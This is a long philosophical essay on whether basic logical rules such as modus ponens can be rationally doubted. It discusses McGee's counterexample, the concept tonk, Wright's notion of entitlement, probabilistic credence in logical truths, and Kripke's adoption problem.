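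Those who agree with him must reject or restrict some rule. Robert Stalnaker's theory of conditionals keeps modus ponens and rejects exportation. McGee keeps exportation and restricts modus ponens to simple conditionals, which contain no further conditionals. He thinks people took modus ponens to be universal because nearly all the examples they had considered were simple, and he recommends that logicians generalise as cautiously as scientists do. He also mentions that modus ponens could be saved in formal notation by translating "if p, then if q then r" as "if p and q, then r". The election argument would then no longer have the form of modus ponens, although in English it still appears to.

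The example may not show that modus ponens leads from truth to falsehood. Zucchi argues in *Language and logic* that, with hindsight, it does, because the premises were true, since Reagan won, and the conclusion was false, since Carter would have won if Reagan had not. But this is a reason to reject "if Reagan had not won, Anderson would have", which is a different sentence from line 3 of McGee's argument. McGee's own claim is about what we have reason to believe. Someone who was certain that a Republican would win could also be certain of McGee's conclusion, because she would have ruled out Carter. The problem arises when she is only fairly confident that a Republican will win. It doesn't arise with simple conditionals. If she is sure that if p then q, and thinks p 72% likely, she should think q at least 72% likely.

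Rubin and Lo Guercio (2024), in *Revisiting McGee's Counterexample to Modus Ponens*, argue that our reactions to the example have nothing to do with validity. Part of their explanation is that "a Republican" is ambiguous, since someone who says that a Republican will win may have Reagan in mind. On that reading, line 1 of McGee's argument becomes "if Reagan wins, then if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will", and the polls give us no reason to believe that. This ambiguity may well affect how people hear the election example, but it can't be the full explanation, because "Uncle Otto won't find gold" is not ambiguous in this way.

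It is harder to put all the blame on modus ponens because conditional proof leads to McGee's unwelcome conclusion by itself. Suppose Reagan doesn't win. Reagan or Anderson will win, so Anderson will. Therefore, if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will. Anyone who accepts McGee's judgement about the election has to restrict conditional proof as well. On the common view Besson describes, the meaning of "if" comes from these two rules. McGee would then be rejecting the general form of both, even though his article is full of conditionals that everybody understands.

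### Can the link be saved?

Hale replied that understanding "if" requires accepting only simple cases of modus ponens. McGee meets this requirement, since he sees every reason to think that the rule has no exceptions in those cases. Peter and Stephen meet it too. But someone who restricts modus ponens because of the paradox of the heap may refuse to infer that 4,999 grains make a heap from "5,000 grains make a heap" and "if 5,000 do, 4,999 do". That conditional is simple, and she seems to understand it. Hale could restrict the claim further, to simple conditionals without vague words, and then exclude the liar sentence and anything else that causes trouble. But he would then be telling a doubter only that the rule works in cases where nobody doubts it.

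Smokrovic instead argues that normal reasoners have spontaneous and perhaps unconscious dispositions to accept the simplest correct inferences, and that having these dispositions is part of understanding. A theory could then override a disposition without removing it, much as a man on a diet is still disposed to eat cake. If someone suddenly asked Stephen whether every vixen is a vixen, he might say "of course" and then correct himself.

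But Williamson claims that Peter no longer has the disposition at all, and Wikforss agrees that it would be ad hoc to insist that Peter has it secretly. People do lose such dispositions. A physics student may begin by assuming that heavier stones fall faster and later lose any inclination to think so, while still knowing what "heavy" means. The reply fits McGee's example even less well. Readers of the election argument usually find the conclusion wrong from the start, rather than feeling drawn to it and then restraining themselves. They are surprised to learn that modus ponens leads to it.

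The dissenters might mean something else by their words, but this is much harder to believe of McGee than of Peter. If Peter uses "every F is a G" to mean that there are Fs and all of them are Gs, then what he says about vixens is wrong only because vixens exist. But he intends to use the ordinary English word and thinks the rest of us are mistaken about it, so he would not be satisfied if we told him that we meant something else. McGee asks readers to judge the election argument using their own word "if", and many of them agree with him. If he means something else by "if", then so do they, and it's hard to see who still uses the word in its ordinary English sense.

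Tyler Burge suggested an intermediate possibility, that someone can use a concept while understanding it incompletely. For example, a man who says that he has arthritis in his thigh is using the ordinary concept of arthritis, but does not understand that arthritis affects only the joints. This may be right about him, but it would be strange to say the same of a logician who has spent years studying conditionals. Williamson insists that his speakers could be experts whose understanding is as complete as anyone's.

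Wikforss accepts Williamson's examples but thinks he goes too far when he denies that understanding has any constitutive link with belief. Williamson says that a speaker understands a word if she has enough of the right causal interaction with the people who use it. Wikforss objects that two people can share a concept without ever interacting. She adds that interaction is not enough unless it includes communication, which already involves understanding. In her view, understanding a word requires accepting enough of the sentences that contain it, but not any particular one.

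This seems the most reasonable position. If someone rejected conditional proof, every case of modus ponens, and "if p then p", we would have little reason to think she meant *if* by "if". But Boghossian needed modus ponens in particular to be unavoidable, and on Wikforss's view a person can reject any one rule as long as she keeps enough of the others.

### Principles that seem true because of what words mean

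Even if understanding a word did require accepting some principle, the principle might not be true. Wikforss mentions Matti Eklund's argument that competence with a word like "true" requires being disposed to accept certain sentences that are not true. Most people who understand "heap" are similarly inclined to think that taking one grain away from a heap always leaves a heap, which cannot be right if a single grain is not a heap.

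The word "true" appears to have two rules. From any sentence we may infer that it is true, and if a sentence is true we may infer the sentence itself. Let L be the sentence "L is not true". We can then reason as follows:

1. Suppose L is true.
2. L is not true. (From 1, because L is the sentence "L is not true".)
3. So L is not true. (Supposing that it was true led to a contradiction.)
4. L is true. (From 3, because we have now established L.)

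In *Inconsistent Languages* (2002), Eklund argues that although these rules cannot all be correct, they attract us because we understand the word "true". He thinks the word still has a meaning, which is roughly whatever comes closest to making the rules correct.

This idea is useful to someone who doubts modus ponens. If understanding "if" makes the rule seem right, it would seem right even if it had exceptions, so its seeming right does not show that it is valid. The rest of Eklund's view may also reassure her, because if "if" means whatever comes closest to fitting its rules, modus ponens should hold in most cases even if it fails in some. But she would have to assume that "if" is unlike "tonk", whose rules nothing comes close to fitting.

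Peter is a problem for Eklund too, since he is supposed to understand "every" without being at all inclined to accept "every vixen is a vixen". Eklund's claim is more plausible about people who learn a word in the usual way than about everyone who understands it. The narrower claim is still enough to explain why a false principle might seem obvious to a whole community.

Kevin Scharp goes further in *Replacing Truth* (2013). He argues that truth is an inconsistent concept and that we should replace it, at least in theoretical work on language and logic. We can keep using "true" in daily life, as engineers keep using Newton's concept of mass. He proposes two concepts that divide truth's rules between them. We may infer from any sentence that it is *ascending true*, and if a sentence is *descending true* we may infer the sentence itself.

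Let D be the sentence "D is not descending true". If D were descending true, we could infer that D is not descending true, so D is not descending true. This conclusion is D itself, so we can infer that D is ascending true. We cannot infer that D is descending true, so there is no contradiction.

Scharp can explain all this because he can use "if" and "not" to do so. It is less clear how someone could replace "if", but logicians may already have begun. The conditional that means "not p, or q" satisfies both exportation and modus ponens, Stalnaker's satisfies modus ponens but not exportation, and McGee describes one that satisfies exportation but not unrestricted modus ponens. If the ordinary word is expected to satisfy principles that it can't satisfy together, one of these might replace it for a given purpose. All three satisfy modus ponens in simple cases, so someone who thought that "if"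 needed replacing could keep most of her reasoning unchanged.

### Russell after 1901

After discovering his contradiction in 1901, Bertrand Russell came to reject naive comprehension. He still understood the concept of a naive set, since otherwise he could not have explained to Frege what was wrong with it. Russell is a better test than Peter of what possessing a concept involves, because he was a real person who was right to reject the rule. Philosophers have proposed at least four links between a concept and its rule: the thinker may have to accept the rule, be disposed to follow it, feel drawn to it, or be answerable to it.

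Russell's case shows that having a concept does not require accepting its rule. If he had needed to believe the comprehension principle to have the concept of a set, he would have lost the concept when he found the contradiction, and his letter to Frege would have made no sense.

A person can be disposed to follow a rule that she doesn't accept. Russell may well have caught himself assuming, when he wasn't concentrating, that some condition determined a set. But even if years of work on the paradoxes had ended this habit, he would not have forgotten what a naive set was supposed to be.

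Feeling a rule's pull is a weaker condition still, since it doesn't require any tendency to believe the rule. Two lines may look unequal to someone who has measured them and has no tendency to believe that they differ, and naive comprehension may have gone on seeming true to Russell in the same way. Eklund links understanding to a rule in this way, and the link probably holds for most people who have met the paradox, but it doesn't seem necessary for understanding. A student who has only worked with the iterative conception can learn in an afternoon what naive sets were supposed to be, without finding comprehension at all attractive.

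The remaining option, being answerable to the rule, fits Russell best. If he had said that the naive set of prime numbers contains 9, he would have made a mistake about naive sets, because by comprehension that set contains only prime numbers, and 9 isn't prime. His derivation also depends on applying comprehension correctly to the condition "x is not a member of x". So the rule determined what counted as using the concept properly, although Russell thought the rule was false and had no obligation to believe it.

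Rattan (2010), in *Intellect and Concept*, defends a link of this kind. He thinks the norms governing our attempts to understand a concept better help determine which concept it is, even while we understand it incompletely. He sets out a puzzle about this, which supposes that a valid argument just is one whose conclusion is true whenever all its premises are. A philosopher could be sure that an argument is valid if and only if it is valid, yet doubt that it is valid if and only if its conclusion is true whenever all its premises are. If the two concepts are the same, she seems to believe and doubt the same thought, which looks irrational. But philosophers often have such doubts, and the doubts seem reasonable.

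Peter and McGee are also answerable to rules in this sense. We can tell Peter that he is wrong about "every", and it makes sense to ask whether McGee is right about "if". But a rule can be bad even if people who use the word are answerable to it. Someone who infers "A tonk B" from B alone has misused "tonk", because its rules don't allow that step, even though those rules are terrible. So someone who doubts modus ponens can admit that she is answerable to it whenever she uses "if".

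Russell could work out what would follow if comprehension were true without relying on comprehension. But she has to use "if", the word she suspects, even to ask what would follow if modus ponens were valid.

### Would an ideal thinker disagree about logic?

McGee may have been wrong about modus ponens, but he doesn't seem to have been irrational. David Chalmers thinks that ideal thinkers, who lack our cognitive limits, would never disagree about logic. *Experiment-driven rationalism* (Garancini 2024) tests this view against actual disputes between logicians. Chalmers suggests that ideal thinkers might be unable to deny the rule for inferring "A and B" from A and B. But in 2018 Gillian Russell offered counterexamples to this rule. One uses an invented sentence that is true when it stands alone and false when it is part of a longer sentence. Joining it to "snow is white" with "and" produces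 a false conjunction, even though each sentence is true on its own.

Tristan Haze has argued that such examples don't work. On Chalmers's view, at least one of these two philosophers must have made a mistake that an ideal thinker would avoid. Garancini finds this awkward, since neither of them seems to be reasoning badly. Chalmers could answer that the confusion is subtle, and that the job of philosophers of logic is to remove such confusions.

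Mark Jago allows rational disagreement about logic but thinks no rational person could endorse an explicit contradiction, or deny that 0 is 0 and not 1. Garancini points out that philosophers have done both. Priest accepts the contradiction about Russell's set, and Hartry Field has argued that mathematical sentences are false. Their work is far more sophisticated than most people's thinking about these matters, so it would be odd to say it fails to meet a minimum standard of rationality.

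Williamson and Jared Warren set no such limit, though for different reasons. Williamson thinks that people can in principle rationally defend any view about logic, and that inquiry will eventually reveal which one is correct. Warren thinks that a language's basic rules constrain its speakers, but that a community could adopt any rules.

Much of this dispute depends on what "ideal" means. If an ideal thinker never makes a mistake about logic, then she never accepts a wrong logic. None of us is ideal in that sense, but falling short of it doesn't make us unreasonable. For example, nobody is unreasonable for being unable to multiply two forty-digit numbers in their head. McGee's readers can assess his reasons for doubting modus ponens, and rational doubt requires no more than that. If an ideal thinker would see at once that McGee was wrong, that would tell us something about modus ponens, but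 we would still need to find out why he was wrong.

Garancini wants to keep some limits on thought but draws them differently, holding that our biology restricts which logics we can understand and that we could rationally consider any view we can understand. Part of the evidence is that people with certain mutations of the gene FOXP2 have serious difficulty speaking and understanding speech, which suggests that human languages cannot develop in just any way.

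This is rather weak evidence about logic. It shows that we need certain genes to use language normally, not that there is some logic we could never grasp. Garancini also accepts that we could not state the principles of such a logic, because if we could, we could conceive of it. So the limits on what we can conceive can never settle a dispute between logicians, because any intelligible restriction on modus ponens, such as McGee's, is already within those limits.

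## Doubting a rule one cannot stop using (from 2004)

McGee could propose restricting modus ponens because he had found cases in which he did not want to use it. Someone who could not stop using a rule would find it harder to take doubts about it seriously. Tonk is a good test case because everyone agrees that something is wrong with reasoning by its rules in the ordinary way.

### A thinker who cannot stop using tonk

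Boghossian denies that anybody could possess the concept tonk, because a person who followed its rules everywhere would infer everything from everything. Suppose instead that Nora follows them only when a tonk sentence comes to mind. When she believes A and considers "A tonk B", she comes to believe it, and when she believes "A tonk B" and considers B, she comes to believe B. Both steps seem obvious to her, and she cannot help taking them. For years this does no harm, because she thinks only of tonk sentences whose parts she already believes, such as "snow is white tonk grass is green".

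One day she considers "snow is white tonk 2 + 2 = 5" and finds herself believing that 2 + 2 = 5. She puts two apples next to two others, counts them, and gets four. The belief fades when she stops thinking about the tonk sentence and comes back whenever she thinks about the sentence again.

Nora ought to doubt tonk's rules. She has no reason to doubt that snow is white, and counting apples has never misled her. Since the rules are all she knows about tonk, she should suspect the concept too. She can have these doubts while still making the inferences, much as Descartes could doubt what he found irresistible once he stopped attending to it. Her doubt can even affect what she does. She can refuse to pay for five apples, and she can carry a card reminding her to ignore anything she has inferred with "tonk".

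Nora cannot stop using tonk's rules, but she can reasonably doubt them, because they have taken her from an obvious truth to an obvious falsehood. So our inability to stop using modus ponens does not put it beyond rational doubt, though it gives us no reason to doubt modus ponens either. Nobody has used the rules for "if" to get from an obvious truth to an obvious falsehood, so we are more like Nora before she thought of the sentence about 2 + 2 = 5.

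Schoenfield (2022) describes doubting induction as wondering whether one can defend it without relying on it. Nora also has an advantage over us here, because she can set tonk aside, judge it by counting and by her other rules, and so reject it. If we set modus ponens aside, we may not have enough left to reach any verdict. We would then have neither a defence of modus ponens nor a case against it.

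Dogramaci's *Apriority* holds that anyone who wonders whether modus ponens is reliable and ends up agnostic is responsible for suspending all reasoning by it. Nora cannot suspend her reasoning by tonk, so the most we can ask is that she disregard the results. A person who disregarded everything she had inferred by modus ponens would have few beliefs left. Agnosticism about the rule would therefore be crippling, but slight doubt need not be, just as a driver who thinks there is a small chance that her brakes will fail can still drive.

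### Evidence from earlier concepts

We should perhaps allow some chance that our concept of "if" is incoherent in a way we haven't noticed. Frege was an exceptionally careful reasoner, yet on the usual account his concept of an extension was incoherent, and we have no reason to think that we are better at inspecting our concepts than he was. The old principles about "same size" also conflicted, and the rules for "true" may conflict as well.

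A contributor to the website AskPhilosophers considers a similar argument about ZFC, the standard theory that replaced naive set theory. The contributor replies that ZFC's designers built it to avoid the older theory's problems, and that decades of intensive study have turned up no inconsistency in it. The contributor calls doubting ZFC without a more specific worry "idle skepticism".

People have used "if" for much longer than ZFC, although nobody designed it to avoid contradictions. Long use alone is weak evidence that a concept is coherent, since people used "true" for thousands of years despite the liar paradox. Better evidence is that logicians have studied the rules for "if" closely and found no contradiction in those rules alone. Frege's extensions, by contrast, had been in print for only nine years when Russell wrote to him, and Frege had been uneasy about them from the start. The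 heap and McGee's election raise specific worries about "if", but they suggest that modus ponens needs restricting in certain cases, not that "if" is as bad as "tonk".

It is hard to estimate how likely "if" is to be incoherent, because the estimate depends on which concepts we compare it with. None of the everyday words "and", "or", "not" and "if" has led to a contradiction by its own rules. Abstract concepts that theorists have pushed to full generality, like *set* and *true*, have a much worse record. I know of no principled way to choose between these comparisons.

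One could also object to using this evidence at all, because the doubter's inference from it relies on modus ponens, the rule she suspects. She reasons that if people as careful as Frege have been wrong about their concepts, she could be wrong about hers; they have been wrong; so she could be. But the reassuring argument also uses modus ponens: if logicians have studied "if" closely without finding a contradiction, it is probably coherent; they have; so it probably is. If we may not weigh evidence with a suspected rule, we lose the evidence that "if" is coherent as well as the evidence that it isn't.

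The objection is more serious for large doubts than for small ones. Someone who is 98% sure of modus ponens can use it to conclude that she should be 98% sure of it, without undermining her position. If she used it to conclude that she should not trust it at all, she would lose her reason for that conclusion. She might then start trusting the rule again, repeat the argument, and go back and forth indefinitely. So the history of incoherent concepts can support a modest doubt about "if" much more easily than complete distrust.

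### Wright's entitlement to trust

Even a modest doubt needs an answer if we may rely only on what we have evidence for. In his half of *On Epistemic Entitlement* (Wright and Davies 2004), Wright denies that we are restricted in this way. He points out that some familiar sceptical arguments show at most that we cannot acquire evidence for certain assumptions, such as that we are not dreaming. Their conclusion, that we have no right to make those assumptions, follows only if every such right depends on evidence. Wright uses "entitlement" for a right to accept something without evidence that it is true.

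Someone who counts the books on a shelf and gets 26 takes for granted that his eyes and memory are working and that no books appear or vanish while he counts. He could have his eyes tested, but he would have to rely on them to read the optician's report. Wright says that every investigation has such presuppositions, and he explicitly includes the integrity of the concepts we use to ask the question. When Boghossian concludes that Argerich is playing today, he likewise presupposes that his concept "if" is in order.

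Wright defines a presupposition of a project as something that we could not doubt in advance without being rationally committed to doubting the project's significance or competence. We are entitled to a presupposition when two conditions hold:

- We have no sufficient reason to believe that it is untrue.
- Any attempt to justify it would rely on further presuppositions that are no more secure, and so on without end.

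The coherence of "if" appears to satisfy both. We know of no contradiction, and any investigation of "if" would need concepts whose coherence we had to take for granted. Wright compares this to riding a bicycle, which always involves some risk that the steering will fail. Checking everything first would paralyse us without making us safer.

But Nora once met both conditions too. Before she thought of the sentence about 2 + 2 = 5, she had no reason to believe anything was wrong with tonk, and she could not have checked it without relying on other concepts. So by Wright's conditions she was entitled to trust tonk until she found the bad case. That conclusion is reasonable, but it means that being entitled to trust a concept is no evidence that it is coherent.

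Wright's account also seems at first to leave no room for doubt. He contrasts trusting something with merely acting as if it were true. If a starving Robinson Crusoe finds some strange fruit, he should eat it, however pessimistic he is, because it will save him if it is edible and leave him no worse off than if he starved if it is poisonous. But he can't form beliefs this way. Nobody can rationally believe that it is snowing because it looks as if it is, while having no opinion about whether her eyes are working. Wright concludes that an entitlement to a presupposition has to be an entitlement to trust it, and that this attitude "excludes doubt".

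His example shows only that we cannot trust something if we disbelieve it or have no opinion about it. A woman who thinks there is one chance in a thousand that her eyes are deceiving her can still believe that it is snowing. Wright also says that we can investigate a presupposition we trust, and that the investigation may go badly. A person could trust "if" while she plans a journey and examine it the next morning.

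His first condition also leaves out weaker reasons for doubt. The history of set theory is not a sufficient reason to believe that "if" is incoherent, so it does not take away our entitlement, but it might be a reason to be a little less than certain that "if" is coherent. Wright tentatively suggests that a conclusion is no better supported than any presupposition we have specific reason to worry about. Frege's mistake seems too general to count as such a reason, but someone does have a specific reason to worry when they apply modus ponens 9,999 times in an argument about a heap of sand.

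### Accepting logic without knowing it

In a later paper, Wright (2018), in *Logical Non-Cognitivism*, asks whether anyone even knows that modus ponens is valid. He argues that experience cannot provide this knowledge, for much the same reasons he gives against Quine elsewhere, and then considers a rule-circular proof:

1. Suppose P.
2. Suppose that if P then Q.
3. Q. (From 1 and 2, by modus ponens.)
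4. If (if P then Q), then Q. (By conditional proof, from the supposition in line 2.)
5. If P, then if (if P then Q), then Q. (By conditional proof, from the supposition in line 1.)

Wright thinks it is not fatal that a similar proof can be given for tonk, because modus ponens is valid and tonk's rules are not. His main objection is that line 5 has to hold for any P and Q, and to see that it does, a reasoner has to ask whether each step would still be good whatever sentences she put in. She is then asking whether the rules are valid, whereas Boghossian's account requires her to reason blindly.

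Wright objects to the suggestion that people simply see that modus ponens is valid. We can check whether bats detect objects by echo because we can find the same objects in other ways, but we have no independent way to find out which rules are valid. He adds that if somebody says reductio ad absurdum is obviously valid, we can sensibly ask her why, and she will probably answer with a short argument: the consequences can't all be true, so the premises can't all be true, so if the other premises are true, this one isn't. He thinks the question would be out of place if she were reporting a pure intuition.

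That last argument is not conclusive, because a person can see that something is so and also have an argument for it. Wright makes a better point with an example about chess. Suppose a community has kept playing chess after losing every copy of the rules. If someone reads a player the rule for the bishop, she will recognise it at once as the way she plays. We may similarly recognise modus ponens as the way we infer. But we also want to know whether the way we infer is valid, and there is no similar question about the bishop.

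Wright concludes that we may have no knowledge that basic logic is valid. He asks whether our beliefs about its validity are anything better than "mere congenial guesses", and answers that they may still be entitlements. If he is right, someone who doubts modus ponens is not overlooking something the rest of us know. But Wright does not recommend doubting it. He says that in the best case there is no reason to doubt such beliefs, even though inquiry cannot confirm them.

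### Rules we need for required projects

Schechter and Enoch had criticised Boghossian for resting our right to use modus ponens on concepts. Their 2008 paper *How Are Basic Belief-Forming Methods Justified?* offers an alternative. They begin with an example from Hans Reichenbach, who tried to justify induction in a similar way. A blind man lost in the mountains feels a trail with his stick. He doesn't know whether it leads to safety or over a cliff, but he follows it because it is his only hope of getting out.

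He needs to survive. Enoch and Schechter think that there are also projects we are rationally required to pursue, such as explaining the world around us and planning for the future. On their account, a thinker is justified in using a basic method if there is a required project for which both of these hold:

- She can succeed in the project by using the method.
- She cannot succeed in the project if the method is ineffective.

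Modus ponens qualifies because we need it, or something very like it, to carry out conditional plans. Suppose a commuter decides that she will drive if the trains are on strike. In the morning she hears that they are on strike. Unless she infers that she will drive, her plan is useless. She has no similar need for the fallacy of inferring "p" from "q" and "if p then q".

Enoch and Schechter also imagine a community that relies on a bad rule, counter-induction, which is roughly the practice of expecting what has always happened to stop happening. These people have no other way to make predictions, but they cannot predict anything with counter-induction either, so their method does not meet the first condition. Enoch and Schechter call this an extreme case of bad luck. Nora's use of tonk fails for the same reason, because a rule that lets her infer anything cannot help her plan. Their account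 therefore explains why her inability to stop using tonk does not justify her in using it.

Enoch and Schechter's account gives a less comfortable result for a community whose "if" is incoherent in a way nobody has noticed. These people make conditional plans and carry them out as well as we do. Enoch and Schechter say that a project succeeds when it achieves enough of its aims to be worthwhile, even if it doesn't achieve them perfectly. So the community is apparently justified in using its "if", even though its rules together lead to a contradiction. If so, our need for modus ponens in planning may justify our use of it but not show that it is valid.

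One could object that needing a method is the wrong sort of reason to believe its results. An offer of money to believe that it is raining may give you a practical reason to believe it, but it is not evidence of rain. Enoch and Schechter answer that nobody is required to earn the money, whereas we are required to explain and plan. They add that we could not count as explaining the world if our beliefs were obviously far from the truth. This is fair, but it ties our justification for using a rule to the rule's working well enough, so we can still doubt that modus ponens works without exception.

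Dogramaci also objects that we may need to be able to reason by modus ponens without every such inference being justified. Similarly, overpopulation among deer might be a good reason to issue hunting licences, but it would not justify every killing, since the herd may already be small enough. Enoch and Schechter could reply that the commuter needs the specific inference made on the morning of the strike. But nobody's plans depend on inferring that one grain of sand is a heap. So planning gives us a reason to rely on modus ponens in everyday cases, but very little reason to rely on it in the cases people actually doubt.

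McGee's restricted rule would also serve the commuter. Enoch and Schechter accept that a thinker might be justified in using either of two closely related methods, and say that the choice between them depends on further considerations. They also say that the justification they describe can be defeated, but leave open whether a justified belief that a method is unreliable would defeat it. Someone who doubts the unrestricted form of modus ponens therefore need not disagree with them.

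### Why probability theory demands certainty

If doubt about logic can be slight, it is natural to measure it. Philosophers call a person's degree of confidence in a statement her credence, and the standard view is that rational credences obey the laws of probability. We can picture these laws by imagining a person with 100 points to spread over all the ways the world could be. Her credence in a statement is the total of the points she puts on the possibilities in which it is true. A logical truth is true in all of them, so it gets all 100 points.

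Another argument for certainty about logical truths comes from betting. Suppose a man is only 98% confident that it will either rain tomorrow or not rain. He should then be willing to sell, for 98 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if it either rains or doesn't. The ticket pays whatever the weather, so he is certain to lose two cents. The law of modus ponens is also a logical truth, so the standard theory requires everyone to be completely certain of it.

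But the theory requires just as much certainty about logical truths that nobody has noticed. In 1893, for example, nobody had noticed that nothing has as its members exactly the things that are not members of themselves. This follows from ordinary logic, whatever "member" means. Frege believed, or was at least committed to believing, that the condition of not being a member of itself has an extension, so he was violating the theory. It would be absurd to call him unreasonable for this. The requirement also could not have helped him, because he did not know that the statement was a logical truth.

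Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Infinite Certainty*, refuses to be completely certain even that 2 + 2 = 4. He points out that someone who is 99.99% confident of a statement should expect to be wrong about one in ten thousand statements of which she is equally confident. To be 100% confident, she would have to expect never to be wrong. He also quotes a complaint that nobody could ever take such certainty back. When we learn E, our new credence in H should be

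P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E).

If P(H) is 1, then "H and E" is as probable as E, so the probability of H given E is also 1. No evidence to which we had given a probability above 0 could lower it.

A reader objects in the comments that probability theory itself depends on the principle of contradiction, so we can't use it to measure doubts about that principle. The objection is a good reason not to take the numbers too seriously. But a person who is slightly unsure of a logical law can still use probabilities as a rough guide, as a carpenter can use a ruler she suspects is slightly off.

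### The dispute over self-doubt

Evidence about our own reliability makes the requirement of certainty harder to accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* gives the example of an eyewitness who identifies a suspect and then learns that eyewitnesses under stress are usually overconfident. Something similar can happen with logic. A student might prove a theorem correctly and then learn that somebody put a drug in her coffee that makes most people botch proofs without noticing.

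David Christensen discusses such cases in *Does Murphy's Law Apply in Epistemology?* (2007). He thinks the student should become less confident of the theorem, even if the drug did not affect her. Her credence in a logical truth will then be below 100%, which probability theory forbids. Christensen concludes that the ideal of respecting the logical facts can conflict with the ideal of respecting the evidence about one's own reliability.

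Michael Titelbaum argues in *Rationality's Fixed Point* (2015) that a mistake about what rationality requires is always a mistake in rationality. Suppose rationality requires the student to believe the theorem, but misleading evidence makes it rational for her to think that rationality forbids believing it. If she believes the theorem, she does what she thinks is irrational, which is itself irrational. If she doesn't, she fails to do what rationality requires. Titelbaum infers that no evidence could make it rational for her to hold this mistaken view.

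Declan Smithies takes a similar line in *Ideal Rationality and Logical Omniscience* (2015). He thinks everyone always has justification for being certain of every logical truth, and that this justification comes from the logical facts rather than from anyone's reasoning. The drug may prevent the student from properly using her justification, but it does not take it away. Smithies says she falls short of an ideal, although she may be doing as well as we could expect of a human.

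I think Christensen gives the student better advice, since she can't tell whether the drug has affected her. But even if Titelbaum and Smithies are right that people should be certain of the true laws of logic, that doesn't help someone who doubts "if". Before Nora found the bad case, she would have agreed with them and counted tonk's rules among the true laws.

### Fifty steps and one suspect word

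The student also thinks that she may have misapplied the rules, whereas the doubter suspects that the rules themselves are bad. The student's kind of doubt is reasonable even without a drug. Schechter, in *Rational Self-Doubt and the Failure of Closure* (2013), argues that someone who makes a very long series of small, competent deductions should suspect a mistake somewhere.

Suppose a proof has fifty steps, she is 99% likely to get each one right, and her mistakes are independent of one another. The chance that she has made no mistake is 0.99^50, or about 0.605. So she should be only about 60% confident that the whole proof is correct, although she is nearly certain of each step.

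This casts no doubt on modus ponens. She could be completely certain of the rule and still worry that she has copied a line wrongly. A computer that checked every step would remove most of her worry, but it wouldn't help someone who doubted the rule, because it would be checking the proof against that same rule. A longer proof also gives her more chances to slip, but if she is 98% sure that modus ponens is valid, she is 98% sure of it however many times the proof uses it.

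Suppose someone has a 2% credence that "if" is incoherent. The number is invented, but it would suit someone who thought about one in fifty comparable concepts had turned out to be incoherent. Let S be the sentence "If it is day, and if it is day then it is light, then it is light", which is an instance of the law of modus ponens. She is certain that if "if" is coherent, S expresses a truth. She assumes that if "if" is incoherent, neither S nor its negation expresses a truth.

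| | "If" is coherent (98%) | "If" is incoherent (2%) | Her credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| S expresses a truth | yes | no | 98% |
| The negation of S expresses a truth | no | no | 0% |

Her doubt about "if" has made her less confident that S expresses a truth, but no more confident that its negation does. We should expect this, because a person who rejects "boche" does not start to believe that Hans is not boche. The result depends on her assumption about incoherent concepts. If she thought an incoherent "if" would make both S and its negation true, as Priest thinks a claim and its negation are both true in the case of Russell's set, she would be 100% confident of S and 2% confident of its negation.

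So far she has not broken the laws of probability. "S expresses a truth" and "the negation of S expresses a truth" are not negations of each other, so her credences in them need not add up to 100%. But most people also accept this principle:

S if and only if "S" is true.

For example, snow is white if and only if "snow is white" is true. If she is certain of the principle, she must be exactly as confident of S as she is that "S" is true. So her credence in S is 98%, and by the laws of probability her credence in its negation must be 2%. But she is also certain that the negation does not express a truth, so by the same principle her credence in the negation must be 0%, which contradicts the 2%.

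She could avoid this by giving up her certainty in the principle. That is reasonable enough, because the principle contains S, so if "if" is incoherent, the principle doesn't express a truth in this case either. She could then be 100% confident of S, as probability theory requires, and doubt only whether the sentence "S" expresses anything. But it is uncomfortable to be completely certain that if it is day, and if it is day then it is light, then it is light, while suspecting that there might be no such thought to be certain of.

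Alternatively, she could keep the principle and let her credences in S and its negation add up to only 98%. This better describes someone who slightly doubts a concept, but it breaks the laws of probability, and the betting argument is supposed to show that she will lose money as a result. Suppose she sells a ticket on S for 98 cents and gives away a ticket on its negation. If "if" is coherent, the ticket on S will pay a dollar, and she will lose two cents. If "if" is incoherent, neither sentence is true, so neither ticket pays and she keeps the 98 cents. The bets therefore guarantee a loss only on the assumption that "if" is coherent, which she doubts.

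## Abandoning a logic for reasons it accepts (from 2015)

Someone who decides that one of her basic rules is faulty still has to change the way she reasons. In lectures in 1974, Saul Kripke argued that nobody can choose a logic as scientists choose a theory. He was attacking Putnam's earlier proposal to drop the distributive laws for "and" and "or" to make better sense of quantum mechanics. In *The Question of Logic*, an edited transcript, Kripke (2024) objects that logical laws are not hypotheses, because we need them to work out what follows from any hypothesis. His best-known argument became widely discussed after Padró (2015), in *What the Tortoise Said to Kripke*, named it the adoption problem.

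### Accepting a rule without being able to use it

Padró imagines a man called Harry who has never used universal instantiation to get from "everything is F" to "this is F". In *The Adoption Problem in the Philosophy of Logic*, Fairbank and Hlobil (2025) adapt a version from Kripke in which such a person believes that all ravens are black. We show him a closed box with a raven inside, and he has no idea what colour the raven is. We tell him that every universal statement implies each of its instances. He believes us, but what we told him is itself a universal statement. To apply it to "all ravens are black", he would have to infer from a claim about every universal statement to a claim about this one, which is the kind of inference he can't make.

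Modus ponens seems to raise the same problem. A statement of the rule is itself a conditional: if you have the premises "p" and "if p then q", you may infer q. Someone who never infers the second part of a conditional from the conditional and its first part cannot apply that statement. Padró concludes that nobody can adopt certain basic principles, where adopting a principle means starting to infer in a new way because one has accepted a statement of it. Accepting the statement only helps people who already infer that way, and they have nothing to adopt. The argument applies Carroll's regress to a learner who, unlike the Tortoise, is trying to cooperate.

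Nobody denies that people can acquire these rules in other ways. A child might learn them from her family, and Harry might acquire them from a pill or a blow to the head. In *Changing Our Logic*, Devitt and Roberts (2023) compare inference to a skill and think a coach could tell Harry what to infer and when until he could do it alone. But a defender of the adoption problem will ask what makes such a change rational if Harry's acceptance of the principle isn't why he makes it.

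### Learning a rule from a statement of it

Padró's argument assumes that a statement can guide Harry only if he infers something from it. Boghossian and Wright doubt this. A tennis player may decide to run to the net after his first serve and stay back after his second, and then act on that decision throughout a match without inferring anything from it. Perhaps a rule of inference can guide a reasoner in the same way.

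They think Harry has a different difficulty, because the statement we give him contains the word "every". If his understanding of that word already commits him to universal instantiation, the statement only makes him aware of the commitment. If it does not, he will read "every" in his own weaker sense and won't take the statement to require any new inference. They think the same problem arises for any logical word that we cannot explain without using it.

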